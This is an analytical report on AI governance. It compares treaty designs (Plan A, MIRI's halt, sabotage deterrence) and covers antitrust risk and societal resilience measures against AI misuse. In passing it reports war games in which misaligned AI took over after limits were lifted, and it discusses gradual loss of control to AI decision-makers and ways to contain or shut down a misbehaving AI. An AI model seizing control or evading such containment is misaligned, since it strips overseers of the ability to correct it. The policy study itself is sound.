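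The problem is worst when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and a state uses the technology throughout its army and economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general has both features, but think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy.

That distinction is becoming harder to draw because developers use the same kinds of chips to train models, serve customers and run AI systems that do research, and because some frontier models no longer need the largest training runs. States could make inspection safer by keeping military computing out of the sites that train frontier models. They could also use a sealed auditing device, which Kokotajlo describes but nobody has built yet, in which one country's AI would examine another's records, report only whether it had found a violation,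 and then be erased.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when states leave inspection out of a treaty. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built the largest bioweapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

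Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had given up its biological weapons, although it had. A trust dilemma can fail in this way, with one side cheating because it wrongly assumes that the other already does.

A frontier data centre is much easier to find than a bioweapons laboratory, because satellites can see a data centre, while a laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous AI, states will no longer be able to make agreements that work without trust.

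Agreements with inspectors can also fail, because verification can expose cheating but cannot keep a government in a deal it no longer wants. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, after little more than two years of operation, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

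### Plan A

Proposals for enforcing a limit differ in what they restrict and in the consequences violators risk. The table compares three proposals with an alternative that relies on mutual restraint.

| Design | What it restricts | How states notice a violation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The pace and methods of frontier AI research | Public research records and tracked chips | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of new data centres |
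| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and dangerous research | Tracked chips, inspectors and intelligence | Sanctions, then force as a last resort |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Bids for AI dominance | Espionage | Cyberattacks or physical attacks |
| Mazarr's alternative | Attacks on other states' AI projects | Intelligence | Retaliation |

Plan A begins in 2029, when the United States and China declare their chips and stop training new models for about six months. Meanwhile, engineers refit existing data centres so they can only serve customers, and start building monitored ones for research. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Developers publish their methods but not their models' weights, and the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

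In the mid-2030s, development pauses again once AI matches the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, and the pause can continue if they don't solve it. With no global regulator, each government regulates its own companies while the others watch, complain and bargain.

This is a slowdown only compared with what its planners expect without it. Economic output would still roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, while a citizens' dividend would support everyone.

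**Mutual vulnerability.** Chips would pile up while the deal lasted, so a later breakdown would be more dangerous. Kokotajlo suggests that a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres. One method is to build chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Another is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or in another country if Canada refused, so that the rival could seize them. The owners would presumably destroy their chips before that happened. Kokotajlo would use both methods, since the code system might have a hidden flaw and a data centre's exposure to a rival's army is harder to fake.

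Destroying data centres is reserved for emergencies. Suppose a Chinese company develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which might also make existing safety techniques fail. Other countries would learn of this from the published research. They could ask the Chinese government to stop it, or threaten tariffs, and would destroy data centres only if they feared the new method more than the economic damage the destruction would cause.

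In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that a threat to destroy a cheating state's chips would be credible. A state that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, so a cheat might bet that nobody will retaliate. The threat also weakens as countries build more chips, because their economies depend on them more and a breakdown of the deal becomes more dangerous. Davidson would ban new data centres and let software improve instead. If that deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race ahead would need time to build more chips.

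Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that new designs are more likely to break safety techniques than extra copies of a familiar model are, and that developers with plenty of compute could use a safer kind of AI even if it took ten times as much compute to run. But he also describes how the bluff could fail. In his scenario, a new American president lets companies start recursive self-improvement after real progress on alignment, and other countries don't wreck their economies to stop it because they think it will probably go well.

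Davidson's argument is stronger until somebody shows that the destruction mechanism works. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's creators, would build more data centres only if covert projects were a serious concern and both verification and the destruction mechanism were reliable. Nobody has yet shown that either is reliable.

**Covert projects.** The planners imagined a secret Chinese project that runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. If a state hid 1.5% of its chips, its visible data centres would have about 66 times as much compute as the hidden project. According to Alexander, the planners estimated that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

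Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, then without a deal the big data centres could do it in months. Anyone who fears covert projects should therefore fear the present race even more. This is a good argument for making a deal, but not for expecting the deal to last. Under Plan A, the visible projects would go slowly on purpose and publish methods that the hidden one could copy. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the hidden chips could do within four years what all the visible ones could do at the start. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on slowing the discovery of new methods.

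Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and would want a deal only if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised they could not catch up. Richard Ngo, another critic, expects domestic politics to drive AI policy more than foreign rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely accepts this, and now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. Regulating first might help China a little, but it would make the invitation more convincing.

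The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, and about ten of them started from an agreement in principle to do something like Plan A. These went better on average than the others, though not always well. In one, the players limited compute without making research public and learned little about alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. War games can reveal gaps in a plan, but they are weak evidence of its odds of success, since the organisers choose the starting point and many of the rules.

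Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He worries more about regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake than about cheating. He thinks such mistakes are more likely, especially in the early years, when regulators have the least experience.

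### MIRI's halt

MIRI's governance team would take most of those judgements away from regulators. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move to a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI that the parties considered safe.

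The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100 chips running at about 40% of their top speed would take five years to perform 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take less than three days, so the treaty depends on finding medium-sized clusters as well as giant ones.

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations could match what takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. Governments would have to monitor scientists as well as chips, which would put academic freedom at risk.

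The AI Futures Project expects that even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade, perhaps into a worse race. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's concern that if all other projects stopped completely, a covert one could eventually overtake them, whereas under Plan A the visible projects could speed up enough to stay ahead.

Supporters of a halt can answer that he is too pessimistic about cooperation, and he admits they may be right. He also says that anyone who is very afraid of regulators' mistakes should prefer a halt. Under a halt, an inspector can check whether a training run broke a size limit without judging whether a new design is safe. Plan A's creators think the best halts would be temporary, with several years of planning before development resumed, which makes them very similar to Plan A.

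The choice between the two plans depends on how long a deal would last and on whether somewhat stronger AI would help safety research more than it would add to the danger. Governments would not have to choose at the start, because both plans begin with counting chips and stopping large training runs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their deterrence strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. MAIM relies on the expectation that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and it needs no treaty. Rivals might first secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres.

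In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr considers the threat to attack a rival's AI sites unconvincing. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Spies are unlikely to know a rival's progress well enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could also block the attack, so the threat may encourage states to hurry.

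Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence. If each state had a 2% chance a year of wrongly concluding that its rival had crossed the threshold for a strike, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be about 33%.

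Defenders of MAIM can reply that saboteurs don't need to destroy every site, because disrupting the few largest data centres or their power supply might delay a critical training run by months. They can also argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to discuss the rules in advance. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect rivals to consider limited attacks, but they treat this as a reason not to race.

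Sabotage could plausibly delay one visible project, but it would be a poor way to sustain a slowdown. A state cannot prove its innocence to an enemy that relies on spies, and after an attack it has a strong reason to hide its next project. Plan A also relies on the threat of destruction, but its participants agree on the targets beforehand and can see the activity they are responding to.

### Restraint without a limit on AI

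Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new capabilities, watch foreign AI closely, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its society more resilient.

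The proposal depends on a prediction that superintelligence will come through many small steps and reach some fields much sooner than others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. If the prediction is right, no state would face a moment when it had to attack or submit, so threats of war would create more danger than they removed. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change this.

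If AI research speeds up sharply, such a threshold is more likely. A promise not to attack would also not stop either country from building an AI it could not control. Mazarr can point out that neither government has yet acted as if a decisive moment were near, and that resilience would help with many smaller dangers in any case.

However, some of the protective measures would make a later treaty harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that a first strike could not destroy it. But inspectors need to know where the chips are, and a rival might easily think that a data centre hidden for safety was a covert project. A government that wants to keep the option of verified limits should protect its data centres in the open, with strong defences and spare capacity.

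### Companies and antitrust law

Companies face similar games, but with more players. Suppose that a company will slow down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will too, and that it thinks each rival is 90% likely to do so. With two rivals, the chance that both comply is 81%, so the company slows down, but with four, the chance that all comply is just under 66%, so it races. A single rival that the company distrusts can also lead it to race.

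A company can also defect without announcing a new model. It could move research to a subsidiary abroad, or fund a start-up that has made no promise. Within one country, a government can fix much of this by using audits and fines to enforce rules such as waiting periods or caps on research compute. Without such a law, companies would have to rely on promises to one another, which are risky under American antitrust law.

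On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

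American courts are usually hostile to agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell, and customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition on price would endanger the public. A joint promise by AI developers to delay better models for safety could be struck down for the same reason.

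The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Companies can reach the same view about a danger without coordinating, and the law generally protects competitors who ask the government for regulation together. A case based only on public statements therefore looks weak, but private messages about who would pause, and for how long, would make it much stronger.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage useful cooperation. Companies in a trust dilemma need conditional promises, where one offers to pause if the others do and the others accept. That exchange looks like the start of a cartel to an antitrust lawyer. Talks about sharing safety tests or reporting break-ins are much easier to defend, since they don't directly reduce what anyone sells.

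In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are lawful, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or let anyone punish a company that broke its promise. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would solve both problems, because companies could comply without making agreements with their rivals.

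## What a broad societal response consists of

A broad societal response tries to make attacks that use AI fail more often and do less damage when they succeed. A treaty or a law can slow the development of new frontier models, but criminals can still use existing ones to write phishing emails and look for holes in a hospital's software.

Cars are an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars weren't getting slower. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes easier to survive, and safety campaigns, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving also saved lives.

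### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. Other writers also include the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and the word has that wider sense here. A bank that teaches its staff to recognise faked voices has adapted to one threat. It is resilient if it also has a good security team and a budget for the next threat.

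A broad societal response prepares society for AI's effects, whereas limiting AI changes what developers build or who can have it, through measures such as waiting periods, export controls and training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The distinction is similar to the one in climate policy between building sea walls and cutting emissions.

A broad societal response can include a lot of binding law. A law that requires a human to approve any nuclear launch counts as adaptation, because it restricts what people do with AI without changing the models. A criminal penalty for using AI to interfere in an election counts for the same reason.

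Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside limits, mainly because limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Limits also block good uses along with bad ones. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student.

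### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as the end of a five-step chain, and people can intervene before each step. In their running example, a criminal uses a new general-purpose model to break into an arms manufacturer's systems through spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for particular people.

| Step | What happens | What people could do |
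|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing personal messages | Limit: train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to it | Limit: release the model in stages and close abusers' accounts |
| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | Avoid: make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | Someone falls for a message and the criminal gets into secret files | Defend: train staff, flag suspicious emails and require a colleague's approval to open the files |
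| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: plant misleading documents among the real ones, and give engineers who know the unwritten details less reason to work for the buyer |

Only the last three rows are adaptation. Their effects multiply, so several mediocre measures can reduce losses more than one good one. Suppose that criminals send 1,000 messages, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $20 million. Halving the number of messages, the success rate and the cost of each success would reduce the total to $2.5 million, while a single measure that stopped 80% of the messages would reduce it to $4 million. But if better AI then let criminals send eight times as many messages, the total would return to $20 million even with all three halved.

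The paper applies the same three kinds of intervention to attacks on infrastructure, election manipulation and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The framework fits the first two well, since hospitals can install backup power before an attack and several countries have rerun elections. As a remedy for loss of control, the paper suggests that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. That remedy works only while people still have the power to use it, so nearly all the protection would have to come from earlier interventions.

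### The three-step cycle

Society also has to keep adapting as the threats change. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people assess the risks, choose among possible responses, put the best ones into practice and measure the results. The arms manufacturer might learn from a developer's safety tests that a forthcoming model writes persuasive messages. It could compare staff training with stricter rules on file access, try each in different departments, and see which prevented more break-ins before starting again with the next model.

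Governments have occasionally taken the first steps in advance. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI to become good at finding software flaws and paid for work to harden infrastructure before it did. The third step is often much slower. For example, people knew for decades that smoking was deadly before governments did much about it.

The cycle begins with information that developers often keep to themselves, so secrecy about frontier models also makes adaptation harder. Bernardi and colleagues propose that developers report their plans, test results and aggregate figures on how customers use their models.

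### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for relying mainly on a societal response is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will depend on people and institutions as well as on the technology. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

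They expect those effects to take decades. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Each stage has limits on how fast it can go, and a better model removes only some of those limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene and the speed of development matters less. They think this would hold even under recursive self-improvement, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI.

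Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that alignment can be the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing. An email filter or a bank's fraud team has a better chance of telling the difference.

Kapoor and colleagues have developed their position since the original essay. They founded a research organisation, STABL, in November 2026 and now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the essay barely discussed. They treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and resilience as the most neglected part. They want to reform institutions as well as protect them. For example, if AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they would ask whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They also criticise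 resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* describes a 2026 survey of 386 technology experts. The experts called for an "institutions-first" plan, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, once AI was much more advanced.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Results from 2026 weaken both predictions without quite refuting them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a comparison in which the ten best AI systems statistically tied with ten professional forecasters but did not beat them. The professionals had led by a wide margin in 2025. *AI systems out-persuade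 expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, though giving to charity is not clearly against one's interests. People who planned around a lasting human advantage in these fields have reason to reconsider.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the theory more broadly, including its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. The argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and factories, but much weaker for a developer's internal deployment. A company can use a new model for AI research without finding customers or waiting for the law to change. Attackers can also adopt AI quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government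 Intervention* (2026), where their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four categories of resilience measure: protecting democratic institutions, building technical and policy expertise, steps that help however AI develops, and steps that assume AI stays under human control. The first three make sense whoever is right about AI, and only the last depends on the essay's theory. For example, releasing the weights of strong models could help defenders everywhere if AI stays controllable, but nobody could recall the weights if it did not.

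### Early access for defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, so they could search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that by June these partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws, an average of about 200 each.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the company opened access further in October. Its generally available models block most cybersecurity work because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Vetted users can now apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models.

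*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean account, describes the three tiers of Anthropic's revised Cyber Verification Program. Defense Access is enough for monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Individual researchers can apply for it, but only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks on a client's systems. The top tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks and the strictest checks. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, and Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

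Early access is a limit on diffusion, in the terms used by Bernardi and colleagues. It gives defenders time to adapt by making other people wait, so the measure that supporters of resilience cite most often depends on some restraint by developers. It also lets one company decide whose defences improve first.

Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's grants for cybersecurity "important but insufficient". They expect open-weight models to match the strongest closed ones within months, and they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that cannot defend themselves now. A hospital with two IT staff could get free access to Mythos and still have nobody available to install the patches.

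### Patching and secure software

The security industry has been through something like this before. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders benefited more, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

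Software companies already pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend these beyond technology companies' products and have security experts use AI to test hospitals, schools and power grids. Large companies could pay for this themselves. A small town's water system would probably need money from the state or national government, which would have to cover repairs as well as tests.

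Operators also need ways to contain an AI that misbehaves. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests capping how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't produce thousands of orders. Jackson also suggests that data centres develop the ability to shut down one customer's AI without cutting off other customers. Local emergency managers may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but not to a data centre whose AI is disrupting the local grid. Clarifying their authority in advance would cost very little.

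### Biosecurity

An attacker who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would make those harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences.

Some of this already exists. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have voluntarily screened their orders since 2009, but a buyer they turn away can look for a company that doesn't screen. A legal duty to screen would cost governments little, since the companies and their customers would pay. Governments would have to fund most disease surveillance, emergency stocks of protective equipment and spare vaccine capacity. Jackson notes that spending on biosecurity would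 also help against natural diseases, so it would not be wasted if no AI-assisted attack came.

### Incident reports and expert staff

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some serious incidents. Records of other incidents are patchy. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't hear about.

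Jackson proposes a channel, modelled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, for anyone to report an AI's misbehaviour, but concedes that the public's tips in that campaign had limited accuracy. Such a channel would be cheap to run, though someone with technical training would have to pick out the useful reports.

Governments have begun to hire people with AI expertise. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute had not been able to test frontier models before release. Now called the AI Security Institute, it regularly tests the leading developers' models. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both are specialist national bodies, and few local governments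 have comparable expertise.

### Help for displaced workers

Jackson argues that supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI makes a country more competitive, because it could otherwise lose much of what AI produces to unrest and political backlash. The closest American precedent, Trade Adjustment Assistance, funded retraining and income support for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It stopped accepting new petitions in 2022.

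A programme to help workers laid off because of AI would be affordable at the number of layoffs reported so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Giving each of those workers $20,000 would cost about $4.2 billion, less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone committed to spending on compute in 2026. The count leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Helping anyone who loses a job would remove the need to prove the cause, but it would cost far more.

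### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He called the idea d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, although he says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. Unlike other accelerationists, he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up.

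Bernardi and colleagues, citing Buterin, recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build and share defensive systems. Defenders can stay ahead if frontier models can find and repair flaws before attackers get models good enough to exploit them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes making defensive AI a third pillar of American strategy, alongside export controls and ethical pledges. The defensive models would learn what normal activity looks like on a network, in credit-card payments or in DNA designs, and flag anything unusual.

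Flagging attacks is hard when they are rare. Suppose a hospital group's network handles ten million logins a day and intruders make ten of them. A detector that catches all ten, but also flags one ordinary login in a thousand, raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. The hospitals would need to pay people to check the alarms, or let the system block flagged logins automatically, which would sometimes lock out a doctor.

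It is also unclear what makes a technology defensive. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether an anti-missile missile is really different from a missile, and whether technologies that stop bad things are always good. The answer depends largely on who has the technology and what else they can do. A tool that finds software flaws helps a company defend itself if it can repair them, but the same tool can help an attacker break in. Vaccines and better ventilation are hard to turn against anyone, so they are a safer use of public money.

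### Who pays?

Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience, unlike restrictions on releasing models, imposes no costs on AI companies. That makes resilience easier to agree on, but it also means hospitals and taxpayers pay for defences against risks the companies helped create. A government could recover some of the money with a levy on AI companies' spending on compute. At a rate of 1%, OpenAI would owe about $500 million for 2026.

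The two authors say governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires a legislature to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the US federal government is not good at. Restricting a few companies is easier, because the president can often do it alone, and more satisfying, because it puts the burden on those who create the risk. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

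Companies face a similar problem. A business that secures its own systems can still suffer when a careless supplier's AI fails, so each business has less reason to invest in security if it expects others not to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers found the same weakness in the protection of infrastructure and suggested that businesses act together. Jackson adds that regional or national governments could take the lead.

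### Net benefits and national advantage

Jackson's main argument is that the country that gains most from AI may not be the first to build the best models, because its gain depends on the benefits left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and unrest. Jackson compares the race for advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries accumulate these net benefits. National strategies in the United States and China mention AI risk, but neither treats the ability to manage it as a source of advantage.

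The paper describes four futures, from occasional small incidents that barely reduce the benefits to near-catastrophic damage that far exceeds them. In the two middle cases, a runner-up whose costs are just 5% lower can overtake the winner of the sprint. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which both countries gain $100 billion a year and the winner starts three years earlier.

| Winner's yearly cost from incidents | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's |
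|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | After 243 years |
| $95 billion | $5 billion | $9.75 billion | After about six years |
| $102 billion | −$2 billion | $3.1 billion | It is ahead from the start |

The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but it is strong only if costs are nearly as large as benefits. Jackson considers the costs of incidents so far relatively modest, which is closer to the first row. In that row, being 5% better at managing risk is worth $1 billion a year, enough to justify some spending on resilience but not to make up for a late start. The calculation also assumes that both countries get the same yearly benefit, but if the winner used its head start to build better AI, the runner-up might never catch up.

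Jackson sets aside the most extreme futures, including human extinction, and presents resilience as an addition to prevention. Within those limits, the paper's approach is useful to governments that care more about winning than about safety, because a country can make itself more resilient without an agreement with its rivals and gets some protection from their accidents as well as its own. It can also recover from an incident without knowing who or what caused it.

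### Public choice

Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide which risks other people should accept. Bernardi and colleagues say that risk assessments should consider the interests and views of everyone affected. A societal response therefore has to include ways for the public to make that decision.

In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents favoured slowing AI, but the result doesn't show what they would give up for a slowdown. Their answers might change if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead in AI.

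American voters rarely get to decide the pace of AI, but on 3 November many voted on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

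These votes are good evidence that people don't want data centres to raise their bills or pollute their air. They are weaker evidence of what people think about the pace of AI, since someone can object to a data centre next door and still use a chatbot every day. The measures were also local, and places that hold such votes may be unusually hostile to data centres. A company that loses in one town can build in another. If enough towns refuse, construction will slow down, but the limit will depend on where people object rather than on how dangerous a model is.

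A state could address some of the complaints by making developers pay for the power lines and generating capacity their sites need. That would not help people who want AI itself to slow down, since they need national legislators to act. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argued that AI did not seem to have decided votes in the midterm elections outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the results had made strong AI legislation much more likely.

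## Whether society can adapt fast enough

Critics of a broad societal response argue that dangerous capabilities spread faster than people can install protection against them. They add that some harms are so severe, or so hard to undo, that nobody would get the chance to learn from the first one, and that a superintelligent adversary could defeat defences built against humans. If all of this is right, a society that relies mainly on adaptation will eventually suffer a harm it cannot recover from.

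The claim about speed applies to today's AI, so it can be tested against evidence. Irreversible harm is mainly a problem in a few fields, such as biological weapons. The claim about superintelligence concerns something nobody is known to have built.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can follow progress towards superintelligence by watching the few developers with the most compute. But to stop novices from using AI to hack a power grid, it has to control a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

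Toner therefore thinks that trying to prevent dangerous capabilities from ever spreading would be invasive and ineffective. The alternative is to use the adaptation buffer well. This is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access. Testers can also extend it by predicting a capability before it arrives, which lets defenders start work sooner.

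Estimates of the buffer's length vary, partly because "widely available" can mean different things. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A criminal gang doesn't have to wait that long, because it can rent servers. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the American lead over China of six to nine months is another rough guide.

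### A worked example

Suppose a model capable of breaking into most hospital networks appears in January. Attackers can download an equally capable one eight months later, but hospitals need 12 months to replace their weakest systems. The hospitals are therefore exposed from September to the following January. The table shows how different changes would affect this four-month gap, counting months from the first January.

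| Change | Capability appears | Wide access | Defences ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Staged access delays wide access by three months | 0 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Hospitals finish in nine months | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| A good forecast lets hospitals start three months early | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Every developer slows to half speed after the capability appears | 0 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
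| Only the leader slows, reaching the capability three months late | 3 | 8 | 15 | 7 |

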